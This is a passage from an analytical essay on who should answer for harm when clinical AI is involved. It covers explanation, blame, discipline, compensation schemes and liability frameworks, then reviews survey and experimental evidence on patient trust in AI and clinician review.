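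Suppose the woman with atrial fibrillation starts her blood thinner, nobody asks about the ibuprofen, and three weeks later an ambulance takes her to the hospital with a bleeding ulcer. She may want an explanation, someone to blame, money for the care she now needs, and professional discipline for anyone who was careless. In a survey by Charles Vincent and colleagues, published in 1994, 227 British patients and relatives who were suing over medical injuries gave much the same reasons. The woman can start with her doctor for all four if the doctor decided alone, but she may have to go to different people for each if software was involved.

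### The duty to explain

An explanation before treatment helps a patient decide. Codes of medical ethics call for care that works and that respects a patient's dignity and choices. Some ethicists conclude that a doctor who relies on an opaque AI result can't fully provide such care. A patient with a frightening diagnosis may refuse to believe it, and so refuse treatment, if the doctor can't tell her how he reached it. A patient choosing between treatments needs to know what each would mean for her. A program may have ranked them by survival when she cares more about keeping her speech. Explanations also help patients put up with side effects, and some evidence suggests that patients follow treatment more closely when their doctors answer all their questions.

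These ethicists allow two exceptions. A doctor may let an opaque program suggest a diagnosis or treatment if she can confirm it from her own knowledge, much as a writer checks a spell checker's suggestions. She may also use one for a patient who has very little to lose, if the patient agrees.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has never met such a standard. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it worked. They still prescribe lithium to stabilize mood, although researchers can't explain how it works. Doctors were right to use these drugs because they had good evidence that the drugs helped, and London thinks the same kind of evidence can justify using an opaque AI system.

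Critics usually reply to London that a psychiatrist who prescribes lithium does know why she chose it for this patient. She knows the diagnosis, how often lithium worked in trials and whether the people in those trials resembled her patient. If the patient had kidney disease, she could explain how that would change her advice. An opaque program might give a treatment a 70 percent chance of success without showing which facts about the patient led to that number.

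This answer is right that not knowing why a drug works is different from not knowing why someone recommended it, but the distinction rules out less AI than it seems to. The woman's doctor could justify a blood thinner from the guideline, the trials and her risk of stroke, even if he had no idea how the software arrived at the same drug. The problem arises when no guideline or trial independently supports the recommendation. The doctor could then say only that patients like her did better when doctors followed the program, if someone had tested this. Some patients would accept that as an honest reason, but others would want more.

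The AMA has put part of the duty to explain on software makers. According to The Hearing Review's *AMA Adopts New Policy for Transparency in AI Tools for Medical Care*, the association wants clinical AI to explain its outputs in terms doctors can understand. Third parties would judge whether it does, and companies could not use trade secrets as an excuse. The AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* adds that doctors may need to see a tool's data sources and how strong the medical evidence is. A company could also meet all of these demands for an autonomous system.

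After an injury, the woman wants to know what went wrong, and the person who made the decision may not be the best one to tell her. A doctor who saw her for ten minutes may remember little, but a well-designed system would have stored every question it asked and every answer she gave. She still needs a person to go through that record with her and admit what it shows. The EU's AI Act places a similar duty on organizations that use AI for some high-risk purposes, including emergency triage. People can ask the organization to explain the system's role in a decision that seriously affected them.

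### Blame and the responsibility gap

Blame seems to depend more closely on who decided. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine does harm and no one can fairly be held responsible. He started from the common view that people are to blame for harm a machine does only if they knew enough about its behavior, and had enough control over it, to prevent the harm. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine usually meets this condition. But a system that learns from data may behave in ways neither could have predicted, and the system can't take the blame itself. Matthias concluded that people must either stop using such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't fill.

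Many philosophers and lawyers reply that the people around a system can share the responsibility, because each controls part of it. The developer decides what the system asks patients, the hospital decides which patients it handles, and a regulator decides whether to allow it. In the woman's case, any competent developer would know that ibuprofen is dangerous with a blood thinner and that supermarket purchases don't appear in medical records. Failing to make the system ask about ibuprofen would be ordinary carelessness, however opaque the rest of the system was. A company that can't predict what its system will do knows this, so patients can blame the company for releasing it without limits or alarms.

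Some unforeseeable harms would remain, but medicine already has those. A patient may die of an allergic reaction to her first dose of an antibiotic when nobody could have known about the allergy. Her family may be angry, but most people would call it terrible luck, and few would say the doctor must be to blame because someone has to be.

When responsibility is shared, each party can blame the others. The lobbying over clinical AI already looks a bit like this. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how the systems perform. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the Food and Drug Administration to avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk, and the AMA wants legal protection for doctors. A patient harmed under shared responsibility may never get an apology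 from any of the organizations involved, so someone has to settle in advance who will respond to her.

Injured people may also blame the wrong person. In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher described a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish a wrongdoer but no one deserves punishment. Medical Brief reports that Derek Angus of the University of Pittsburgh, speaking about an AI summit held by the journal *JAMA*, expects cases in which something seems to have gone wrong and "people will look around to blame someone".

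Requiring clinician review would give these patients someone to blame, but the blame wouldn't necessarily be fair. Bettelheim describes a case that worries the AMA, in which an AI system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor can't check what went into it. That doctor fails Matthias's condition, as the developer of an unpredictable system does, because she didn't know about the problem and couldn't have found out.

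### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this doctor's position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can take the blame for a failure they barely controlled, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misunderstood the problem and made it worse, and much of the blame fell on them. Another example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and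 the pilots stalled the plane. The pilots made serious mistakes, but years of automation had given them little practice at handling such a situation.

A doctor who must sign off on AI decisions could easily end up in the same position. KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (2026) is an opinion piece by a former independent medical examiner in Texas, whose job was to give opinions that could stand up in court. The examiner writes that real review takes a framework, the patient's records, time to compare them and the authority to reach a different conclusion. A clinician who gets a finished note and a button to approve it has a reviewer's liability but few of these things. The vendor's terms of service may make matters worse, because the clinician has agreed to them and they say the judgment was hers alone.

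A family in Alabama sued for wrongful death over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. Bettelheim reports that the developer escaped liability because its license agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. A legal duty of clinician review could give every developer a similar defense. The patient could sue the doctor, but she might lose her claim against the company that made the mistake, which is often better able to pay and to fix the software.

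Mache, Bernburg and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care*, interviewed 28 German primary care physicians, who broadly agreed that clinical judgment should remain central and raised concerns about how AI would affect their autonomy and accountability. Medical Economics' *Are physicians responsible for AI errors?* (2025) describes doctors as in a "no-win" position because they are accountable for decisions made with AI that they may not fully understand.

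### The AMA's division of responsibility

On October 29, 2026, the AMA published a framework that tries to keep doctors from taking the blame for AI failures outside their control. It covers responsibility for decisions, actions and failures involving clinical AI (Muoio, 2026, *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*). Physicians, developers and the health systems that deploy AI would each have distinct responsibilities for preventing harm. The association thinks it is unfair to make doctors the last barrier between faulty software and a patient when other people build and install that software (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

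The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). These contract terms can shift the cost of a lawsuit from one party to another, for instance from a software company to the hospital that bought its product. The AMA is right to care about them, because they could undo a sensible division of responsibility set by law.

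In November the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when they use an AI product as intended and it injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires doctors to use a product that causes a harmful error, the AMA says that organization should be responsible.

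The AMA is asking that doctors stay in charge of these decisions and that others pay for some of the mistakes. Its critics could fairly say that this suits doctors very well. But the position follows a consistent principle, that people should answer for what they control. The woman's doctor could have asked about painkillers, so he should answer for not asking, and the developer should answer for a hidden error in the way its software calculated her risk.

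But this principle weakens the AMA's own case for clinician review, which depends partly on physicians' accountability. If doctors don't answer for errors they couldn't realistically have detected, their review provides accountability only for the errors they could have caught. For the rest, patients have to hold the company responsible anyway.

### What mock jurors hold against radiologists

In the United States, juries often decide whether a doctor was negligent, so their reactions to AI could matter as much as any framework. Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University tested this by asking 652 adults to read a malpractice case in which a radiologist had missed a bleed in a patient's brain. They described the AI differently to different readers. The results, as Nonalgorithmic reports them, were:

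| What the mock jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56.3% |
| An AI system had flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| An AI system had flagged the bleed, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

The mock jurors apparently took the flag as evidence that a careful radiologist would have seen the bleed. That inference is reasonable if the AI is usually right, but much weaker if half its flags are wrong. If the 652 people were divided evenly among these three versions, each group had about 217. The 16.6-point gap between the first two groups would then be very unlikely to be due to chance, but the 7.5-point gap between the first and the last could well be. It is therefore safer to conclude that telling jurors about false alarms removed the extra blame than that a bad AI system protects a radiologist.

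In a second study, published in 2026, Bernstein and colleagues varied how the radiologist read the scan. About 75 percent of mock jurors sided against a radiologist who read it only after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. The jurors apparently judged how much care the radiologist had taken, as well as whether the patient's bleed was missed.

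A radiologist often can't choose between these ways of working. A hospital may buy AI so that its radiologists can read more scans a day, and then have them read each scan once, with the AI's flags already visible. If one of them wrongly dismisses a flag, jurors may blame her for a routine her employer chose. This is quite close to what Elish described, although reading vignettes alone differs from sitting through a trial and deliberating with eleven other people.

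According to HealthExec, W. Nicholson Price II and colleagues wrote in *JAMA* that doctors would probably be able to cite AI advice in their defense well before courts held them liable for rejecting it. They added that the law could change quickly. The mock jurors complicate this prediction, since they already seem willing to hold a rejected warning against a doctor. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that the standard of care may come to include AI, in which case a doctor might also have to justify not using it.

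A radiologist who fears a lawsuit has a reason to agree when the software flags a bleed, even if she thinks it is wrong, because an unnecessary follow-up scan is much less likely to end up in court than a missed bleed. Defenders of clinician review want a person who will overrule the software when necessary, but holding that person liable may make her less willing to do it. Courts could reduce this pressure by letting jurors hear how often the software raises false alarms.

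### Who can lose a license

Professional discipline seems to be the strongest argument for having a human decision-maker. A licensing board can investigate a doctor, order more training or end the doctor's career, but it can't do any of this to a program.

Boards and hospitals have also dealt with clinicians who sign work they haven't checked. According to Healthcare Brew (2025), some clinicians have faced lawsuits, discipline or the loss of hospital privileges for copying old observations into a patient's record instead of writing a new assessment. Signing sixty AI-prepared orders unread is a similar failure, and a board could treat it the same way.

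The Federation of State Medical Boards took a strict position on physicians' responsibility in its 2024 principles on AI. Jesse Ehrenfeld of the AMA complained to Law360 that the principles made the physician "solely liable" for harm from these tools, whereas the AMA believes liability should be shared. The Harvard health lawyer Glenn Cohen was surprised by the emphasis on physicians and suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or implement AI poorly.

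When AI software makes an error that a doctor couldn't have caught, suspending the software would serve the protective purpose of discipline better than disciplining the doctor would. Disciplining her would leave the same software running in other clinics, while a suspension could quickly protect patients in all of them. Utah can do something like this by ending a pilot, and the Food and Drug Administration has powers over AI that counts as a medical device. This protection depends on the regulator learning about the errors and being willing to act.

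They are less good at making particular people feel responsible. A fine may be a minor expense to a large company, and the employee who decided not to test for over-the-counter painkillers may never hear about the woman's ulcer. A partial remedy is to make one person professionally answerable for the whole system. The AMA tells health systems that establishing accountability is the first and most essential step in adopting AI, and that it should begin with their executives. If a hospital's medical director had to approve each system and monitor its results, a board could discipline that director for doing it badly.

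### Paying for the injury

Compensation has to come from someone with money, and the law often makes people pay for harm they didn't personally cause. A hospital usually has to pay when a nurse it employs is negligent, even if its managers did everything right and nobody reviewed the nurse's decision first.

At present, though, it can be hard to win compensation for injuries caused by software. Stanford HAI (2024), Stanford University's institute for AI research, analyzed 51 cases in which people claimed that software had injured them. The cases involved defective programs for managing care, doctors' use of software to make decisions, and faulty software in medical devices. The institute concluded that people injured by AI may struggle to bring a claim under traditional product liability, because software is intangible and its workings are opaque. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University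 of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are nonetheless coming to hold the companies that design, train and deploy AI responsible for what it does.

Lawmakers have several ways to make a claim easier, and only the first of these depends on clinician review:

| Arrangement | Who pays | What the patient must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Malpractice claim against the reviewing clinician | The clinician, insurer or employer | A competent clinician would have caught the error |
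| Treating the company as a provider | Whoever controls the system | The care fell below the accepted standard |
| Strict product liability | The manufacturer | The product was defective and caused the injury |
| Compensation fund | Companies, clinics or taxpayers | The treatment caused the injury |

Utah's draft law uses the second arrangement for systems that act before a clinician has reviewed the case. The main attraction of this arrangement is that the patient can bring a familiar kind of claim against a party that can pay, but it is hard to decide what standard of care to apply, which is the main difficulty. If the AI makes a mistake that a good doctor would also have made but most competing systems would have avoided, a court has to decide whether to compare it with doctors or with other systems. Comparing it with doctors would be easier for juries at first, but companies would have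 little reason to improve their systems once they matched doctors.

Under strict liability, the patient doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, but she usually has to prove a defect. A wrong recommendation doesn't always mean the software was defective, since even an excellent system will sometimes be wrong. EU countries have until December 9, 2026, to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive that treats software, including AI, as a product. Under the directive, when technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one if the injured person shows that it is likely. This would help a patient who can't find out how a system calculated her dose.

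A compensation fund goes further by removing the need to prove either carelessness or a defect. In New Zealand, patients injured by treatment claim from a public accident scheme and generally can't sue for compensation. Other bodies handle complaints and professional discipline, so patients can be compensated before anyone decides who was to blame. The scheme covers treatment given by registered health professionals or at their direction, so a country that copied it would have to extend it to cover autonomous clinical AI.

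Whether a fund is affordable depends on how often the software hurts people. If *p* is the chance that a renewal causes a serious injury and *L* is the average payment, each renewal has to contribute

levy = *p* × *L*

plus the cost of running the fund. Suppose the average payment is $200,000. If one renewal in 100,000 causes a serious injury, the levy is $2. If one in 20,000 does, it is $10, which is more than twice what Doctronic charges for a renewal. A service that couldn't pay this levy would be cheap only because injured patients were covering part of its costs.

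The main weakness of a fund is that it can give companies little financial reason to prevent injuries. In the same example, if asking about painkillers reduced serious injuries from one in 20,000 to one in 100,000, a company that paid for the injuries it caused would save $8 per renewal by adding the question. If every company paid the same flat levy, it would save almost nothing. A fund therefore has to charge careless companies more, or a regulator has to force them to improve.

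Making companies pay for every injury could also harm patients if doctors kept paying only for negligence. Suppose AI injures 10 of every 100,000 patients and doctors injure 20, but only 5 of those 20 can prove negligence. The AI company would pay out twice as often although its system was twice as safe. Some clinics would go back to using doctors because it cost them less, and more patients would be injured. A fund that covered injuries from both would avoid this.

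### A responsible party or a human decision

Premise 3 strongly supports requiring a responsible party, one that can be identified and contacted, for every consequential decision. That party must be able to change or stop the system, see its records and pay for the injuries it causes, and it must send someone to talk to the woman when she is in the hospital. A "named prescriber" who has never seen her and controls nothing doesn't meet these requirements, and neither does a company whose terms of service deny responsibility.

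The case for a human decision each time is much weaker. Computers in US medical laboratories already release many routine results without anyone looking at them individually, and doctors act on those results every day. A laboratory that runs complex tests must still have a qualified director, who is responsible for its overall operation and the quality of its results. If a badly maintained machine reports the wrong potassium level and a patient is hurt, she can sue the laboratory and complain about its director, even though no human decided to release that result.

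Choosing a treatment involves more judgment than measuring potassium, and defenders of clinician review can say that the laboratory's kind of accountability lacks a personal explanation and apology. A doctor who weighed the woman's fear of a stroke against her risk of bleeding can explain her reasoning to the woman and apologize for getting it wrong. A medical director can apologize for the system, but not for a judgment she didn't make. Some patients would value the doctor's apology more than the compensation. But a doctor who clicked "approve" on the woman's prescription without opening it couldn't offer that apology either.

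## How patients respond when AI takes part in their care

According to premise 4, patients lose trust when AI decides without a clinician. Most surveys and experiments are about doctors who use AI as an aid, so they test the premise only indirectly. People usually rate care lower when they hear that AI was involved. The drop is often small, and putting a doctor in charge of the AI doesn't always prevent it.

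### The same advice under different labels

In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed people four online exchanges in which a patient asked about quitting smoking, a colonoscopy, agoraphobia or acid reflux. Everyone read the same answers, but one group believed a doctor had written them, another an AI chatbot, and a third a doctor working with AI. The first experiment had 1,050 participants of about 60 nationalities. The second had 1,230 British adults who matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity.

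Readers found the answers less reliable and less empathetic when they thought AI had written them, but just as easy to understand. In the first experiment, the difference in reliability ratings was small, at 0.28 standard deviations. If one reader were picked at random from each group, the reader who thought a doctor had written the answers would give the higher rating about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. In the second experiment, readers were also less willing to follow advice that involved AI, by at least 0.31 standard deviations.

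The third group's ratings pose a problem for the doctors' associations, because readers rated answers from a doctor working with AI as no more reliable or empathetic than answers from AI alone. If patients in clinics react the same way, clinician review won't restore the trust lost by using AI. However, Reis and colleagues cite another experiment in which people trusted a combination of human and AI more after being assured that humans would make the final decision, so patients may need to be told what the doctor does.

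Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, also compared a human with AI working alone, which is closer to what premise 4 describes. They showed 1,502 American adults advice that supposedly came from a nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. On questions about cholesterol and chest pain, readers rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice at 3.53 out of 5, the AI nurse's at 3.13 and ChatGPT's at 3.21. A score of 3 meant "moderately credible", so on average readers found the AI advice at least moderately credible, though less credible than the human nurse's.

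The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Advice that fitted common sense scored 3.46, while accurate advice that went against it scored 3.12. A doctor and a chatbot will both have trouble convincing a worried man that his chest pain is probably acid reflux.

### Doctors who say they use AI

People also seem to think less of doctors who use AI. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults made-up advertisements for family doctors. Some advertisements didn't mention AI, and others said the doctor used it for administration, diagnosis or treatment. Willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 out of 5 with no mention of AI to 3.32 when the doctor used it for administration and about 3.15 for diagnosis or treatment. Trustworthiness ratings fell from 3.88 to between 3.61 and 3.66.

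Reis and colleagues call these effects relatively small. Premise 4 also doesn't easily explain the drop for administrative AI, because software that handles appointments doesn't take any medical decisions away from the doctor. Some participants may dislike AI in general, or wonder why a doctor would advertise it.

Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*, found a much larger drop. In June 2024 they asked 1,762 American adults to imagine having moderate symptoms and considering a visit to "Doctor M", who had average experience. On a scale from 0 to 1, the intention to seek the doctor's help averaged 0.50 when the description didn't mention AI, 0.34 when it said he used AI moderately, 0.30 when it said he used it extensively, and 0.63 when it said he didn't use it.

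Chen and Cui's main comparison combines the two groups whose doctor was not described as using AI, which gives a gap of about 0.25. The gap is about 0.18 when the comparison includes only people who read nothing about AI. This is still large, but the description gave ChatGPT as its example of AI. A patient could reasonably avoid an average doctor who relies heavily on a general-purpose chatbot and still accept one who uses a system tested for her condition.

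*The Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Patient-Physician Trust* (Zondag, Rozestraten and colleagues, 2024) describes a Dutch experiment that found no clear loss of trust. In 2019, the researchers asked 398 current and former hospital patients to imagine either having rheumatoid arthritis or being the parent of a premature baby with possible sepsis. The doctor in the scenario recommended treatment with or without the help of software. Trust was high in every group, and the overall differences weren't statistically significant. But with about 100 people per group, the study had only about an even chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Reis and colleagues found for reliability.

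Some of the disagreement may come from what the AI does and when the doctor looks at it. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked people in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. In some versions the AI only highlighted features in an image of the eye. In others it also suggested a diagnosis. The second of their two experiments, with 570 participants, also varied whether the doctor saw the AI's output from the start or only after forming a view. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7:

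| How the doctor used AI | Trust in the decision | Willingness to follow the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.17 | 5.54 |
| AI highlighted features, seen from the start | 5.51 | 5.89 |
| AI highlighted features, seen after the doctor's own assessment | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| AI suggested a diagnosis, seen from the start | 4.87 | 5.38 |
| AI suggested a diagnosis, seen after the doctor's own assessment | 5.35 | 5.67 |

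People trusted the decision more when AI highlighted features than when the doctor worked without AI. They trusted it less only when the doctor saw a suggested diagnosis from the start. The mock jurors were similarly harder on a radiologist who read a scan only after seeing the AI's flag. Both groups apparently wanted evidence that the doctor had thought about the case first.

Schaffernak and colleagues' participants were about 25 years old on average, mostly women and mostly part-time students with jobs, so older patients with eye disease might answer differently. The participants' willingness to follow the doctor's advice changed less than their trust. Every story ended with a worrying result that needed treatment, and people may follow advice about such a result to be safe, even if they dislike how the doctor reached it.

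### What patients say they want

Surveys show that patients clearly prefer a human decision-maker. For *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) surveyed 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. The patients generally supported AI but preferred physicians to lead decisions. According to New Atlas, 72.9 percent wanted AI to assist while clinicians made the final decision, and only 6.6 percent were comfortable with a diagnosis made entirely without AI. The hospitals didn't choose patients at random, so these figures may not represent patients in general.

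Chen and Cui cite older surveys that asked people about AI both as an assistant to a doctor and on its own. In one on skin cancer screening, 94 percent would accept AI that assisted a doctor, but only 41 percent would accept AI alone. In another, on brain surgery, the figures were 47.7 and 17.7 percent. These surveys are among the best evidence for premise 4, although respondents were predicting their reactions to something few of them had experienced.

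Americans may be getting warier of AI in their care. In January 2026, Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026) found that 42 percent of 1,007 adults were open to it, down from 52 percent in 2024. The share who thought AI could make some health processes more efficient fell from 64 to 55 percent. The polling firm SSRS gives a margin of error of 3.5 points for the 2026 poll. If the 2024 poll was about as precise, the 10-point fall in openness is probably not due to chance. Ravi Tripathi, the center's chief health informatics officer, attributes the fall to a normal hype cycle and expects openness to recover within two to five years.

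People's answers also depend on how specific the question is. TUN's *Most Patients Trust Doctors Over AI, but Welcome Cancer-Detecting Tech* reports that only 17 percent of people in a study led by Michael Sobolev and Patrycja Sleboda trusted AI as much as a human expert to diagnose health problems. Medical Economics (2026) reports that participants responded more positively to a specific tool for detecting cervical cancer than to AI diagnosis in general. A poll about "AI in health care" may therefore understate how many people would accept a particular system after hearing what it does.

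Patients who explain their answers at length often mean different things by oversight. Many of Schaffernak and colleagues' participants wanted the doctor to make a diagnosis independently, then use the AI as a second opinion. One said it was essential that "the physician questions the results and does not blindly trust the AI". Human review was also a major theme in *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management* (Alves, Alhussein and colleagues, 2025), based on workshops that included 11 people with Parkinson's disease and six health professionals.

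Other patients judged oversight by who was responsible for the system. Men whose prostate cancer diagnosis involved AI based their trust on accountable professionals and earlier good care, according to *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*. One explained his trust by describing his hernia operation, knee replacement and shoulder treatment. In *Cautious optimism*, Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025) heard from 20 people in Britain, most from minority or marginalized groups, who held regulators mainly responsible for preventing harm from medical AI. A hospital could satisfy some of these people with audits and a responsible director, while others would want their own doctor to look at the scan.

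Long relationships with doctors may also protect trust. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, participants generally said that their opinion of their doctor wouldn't change if the doctor used AI, and one said it might improve. Some had known their doctors for years. The experiments, by contrast, described strangers such as Doctor M, and readers knew almost nothing about them except whether they used AI. That fact would plausibly matter more when judging a stranger. If so, AI will do the least damage to trust where a patient already has the kind of relationship that the doctors' associations want to protect.

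### What patients do

Despite these reservations, about a third of American adults use chatbots for their health. In a survey of 1,343 adults in February and March 2026, the health policy organization KFF (2026) found that 32 percent had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* put the share at 34 percent in June. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) put it lower, at one in four adults, or over 66 million people.

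KFF found that 58 percent of people who used AI for physical health followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42 percent of those who used it for mental health. Ohio State reports that 51 percent of the adults it surveyed had made an important health decision with AI without consulting a professional. That figure is probably a share of AI users rather than of all adults, because KFF found that only about a third of adults use AI for health at all.

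Of those who asked about physical health, 92 percent were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, but 19 percent were very satisfied. Some users would otherwise have had no care. About one in five said a major reason for turning to AI was that they couldn't afford a provider, and about as many had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment. These people may use a chatbot without thinking it is as good as a doctor.

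At the end of the second experiment in Reis and colleagues' 2024 study, participants could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. Of those who thought a doctor wrote the answers, 19.3 percent saved it, compared with 18.5 percent for AI and 22.9 percent for the two together, and the differences weren't significant. Saving a link takes little effort, so this shows curiosity more than trust, but people who rated AI lower were apparently still willing to try it.

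Chatbots can also strain a patient's relationship with a doctor who isn't using AI, and a rule about who signs prescriptions wouldn't repair that. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients*, some patients hid their chatbot use because they feared their doctors would belittle them. One man with stomach cancer said that when he mentioned what ChatGPT had told him, his doctor threw the paper down in front of him and said ChatGPT should examine him.

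There is much less evidence from patients who have used an AI service in a clinic. In *Perceptions and insights*, Knyahnytskyi, Eadie and colleagues (2025) studied a psychiatric clinic in Kingston, Ontario, where AI read patients' accounts of their problems and suggested what care they needed and how urgently. A psychiatrist confirmed every suggestion. Of 101 patients, 45 completed a survey. They liked getting care faster and said that human oversight was important for accuracy. The study had no comparison group, and some of the researchers had helped develop the system, so it can't establish whether trust rose or fell.

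It also cannot show what would have happened without the psychiatrist. Utah's prescription pilot could be a better test. Researchers could ask patients how much they trust Doctronic and their own doctors before and after the AI renews a prescription on its own, and compare their answers with those of patients whose renewals a doctor approved.

### Which patients are warier

Patients who distrust medicine don't necessarily distrust AI more. Landrum and colleagues measured medical skepticism by asking people, for example, whether they understood their own health better than most doctors do. More skeptical people rated the AI nurse as more competent, with a correlation of 0.18, and rated the human nurse as slightly less trustworthy and honest. They did not rate ChatGPT any higher. The correlations are weak, but they suggest that AI could reach some people who already avoid doctors and whom a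 doctor's signature would do little to reassure.

Younger adults use AI more. In KFF's survey, 28 percent of those under 30 had asked it about their mental health, compared with 8 percent of those 50 and over. Young users were also much more likely to lack a regular provider or an appointment, so their higher use may not mean they trust AI more. Chen and Cui found that people of different ages, education levels and political parties were about equally put off by a doctor who used AI.

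KFF also found that 21 percent of Black adults and 19 percent of Hispanic adults had used AI for mental health advice, compared with 12 percent of White adults, but found no such difference for physical health. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults in which White adults were more likely than Black or Hispanic adults to want to know when AI makes a diagnosis or reads a scan. Neither result measures trust directly, but they don't support the idea that groups with less trust in doctors are especially opposed to AI.

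There is only weak evidence that people are more likely to insist on a human when more is at stake. In Landrum and colleagues' experiment, the human nurse's advantage was no larger for chest pain than for cholesterol. Schaffernak and colleagues found the same pattern in an emergency as in routine screening. Zondag and colleagues did find that women, but not men, rated the doctor who used software as less competent and less honest in the case of the sick baby. That result comes from only 94 women, in one of several subgroup analyses, so it needs repeating.

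### What attitudes can justify

Attitudes toward AI can change, which makes them a weak basis for a permanent rule. KFF found that 69 percent of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it to give reliable health information, compared with 18 percent of those who hadn't. Some of this gap exists because people who trust AI are more likely to try it. Chen and Cui also found that frequent users of AI were less put off by Doctor M's use of it. But Ohio State found that openness to AI fell during the two years in which chatbots became part of many people's lives, so defenders of AI can't assume that patients will accept it as they become familiar with it.

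Attitudes may also rest on false beliefs. Chen and Cui suggest that some people who say they know a lot about AI may underestimate what it can do. In Reis and colleagues' 2024 experiments, a doctor had produced all the answers by editing ChatGPT drafts, so readers who thought the answers labelled as a doctor's were more reliable perceived a difference that didn't exist. People who can't judge medical advice have to consider its source, so this mistake wasn't foolish. But readers who preferred the doctor only because they expected more accurate answers should change their minds if they see better evidence about accuracy.

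Some people may keep their preference despite that evidence. *Patients’ Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* describes earlier research in which most people preferred a human provider even at a higher risk of misdiagnosis. They understood the risk but valued something else more, perhaps the goodwill that Baier thought trust depends on. A health system has some reason to respect that choice, but less reason to impose it on patients who would rather have the lower risk.

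Premise 1 was about well-placed trust, but even stable, well-informed attitudes show only whether people trust AI. Suppose a survey found that patients trusted male surgeons more than equally good female ones. No hospital should respond by letting only men operate. The comparison is imperfect, because excluding female surgeons would wrong them and harm their careers, which isn't true of software. But in both cases, patients' distrust doesn't show that they would get worse care.

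Defenders of clinician review can reply that a health system works only if people are willing to use it. The woman with atrial fibrillation might refuse a blood thinner from software but accept the same tablet from her doctor. Her doctor would then lower her risk of a stroke by being involved, even if her distrust of the software was a mistake and he added nothing to the recommendation. Townsend and colleagues describe public distrust as a significant barrier to adopting technology, and say that involving the public can make AI development more legitimate.

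A small loss of trust could cancel a gain in accuracy. Suppose doctors give the right advice to 90 of every 100 patients, and 90 percent of patients follow it, so 81 patients get the right advice and act on it. If software gives the right advice to 95, it does better only if more than about 85 percent of patients follow it (81 ÷ 95), so a fall of five percentage points in the share who follow advice would cancel its advantage. Nobody has shown whether autonomous AI would cause such a fall in practice, because the experiments measured what people said they would do.

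This reply is a good reason to introduce AI gradually, explain it and let wary patients see a doctor. It is a weaker reason to require clinician review for everyone, because it applies only where review makes patients more willing to accept care. Reis and colleagues' readers were no more willing to believe a doctor working with AI than AI alone. The woman's neighbor may already trust the software and be unable to get an appointment for two months. Making him wait for a doctor's approval would not increase his trust, and he might have a stroke while he waits.

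## Whether clinician review does what the argument needs

The neighbor's wait would be easier to justify if the doctor's approval made his treatment safer. Premise 5 is only that clinician review preserves trust and accountability without making care worse. Doctors who review AI outputs will catch some mistakes and introduce others, so whether the premise is true depends partly on which they do more often.

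### How review can add errors

Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those wrong outputs that the clinician corrects, and *w* the share of right outputs that the clinician wrongly overrides. Then

error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Review reduces errors only if the clinician fixes more mistakes than they add, that is, if *e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*.

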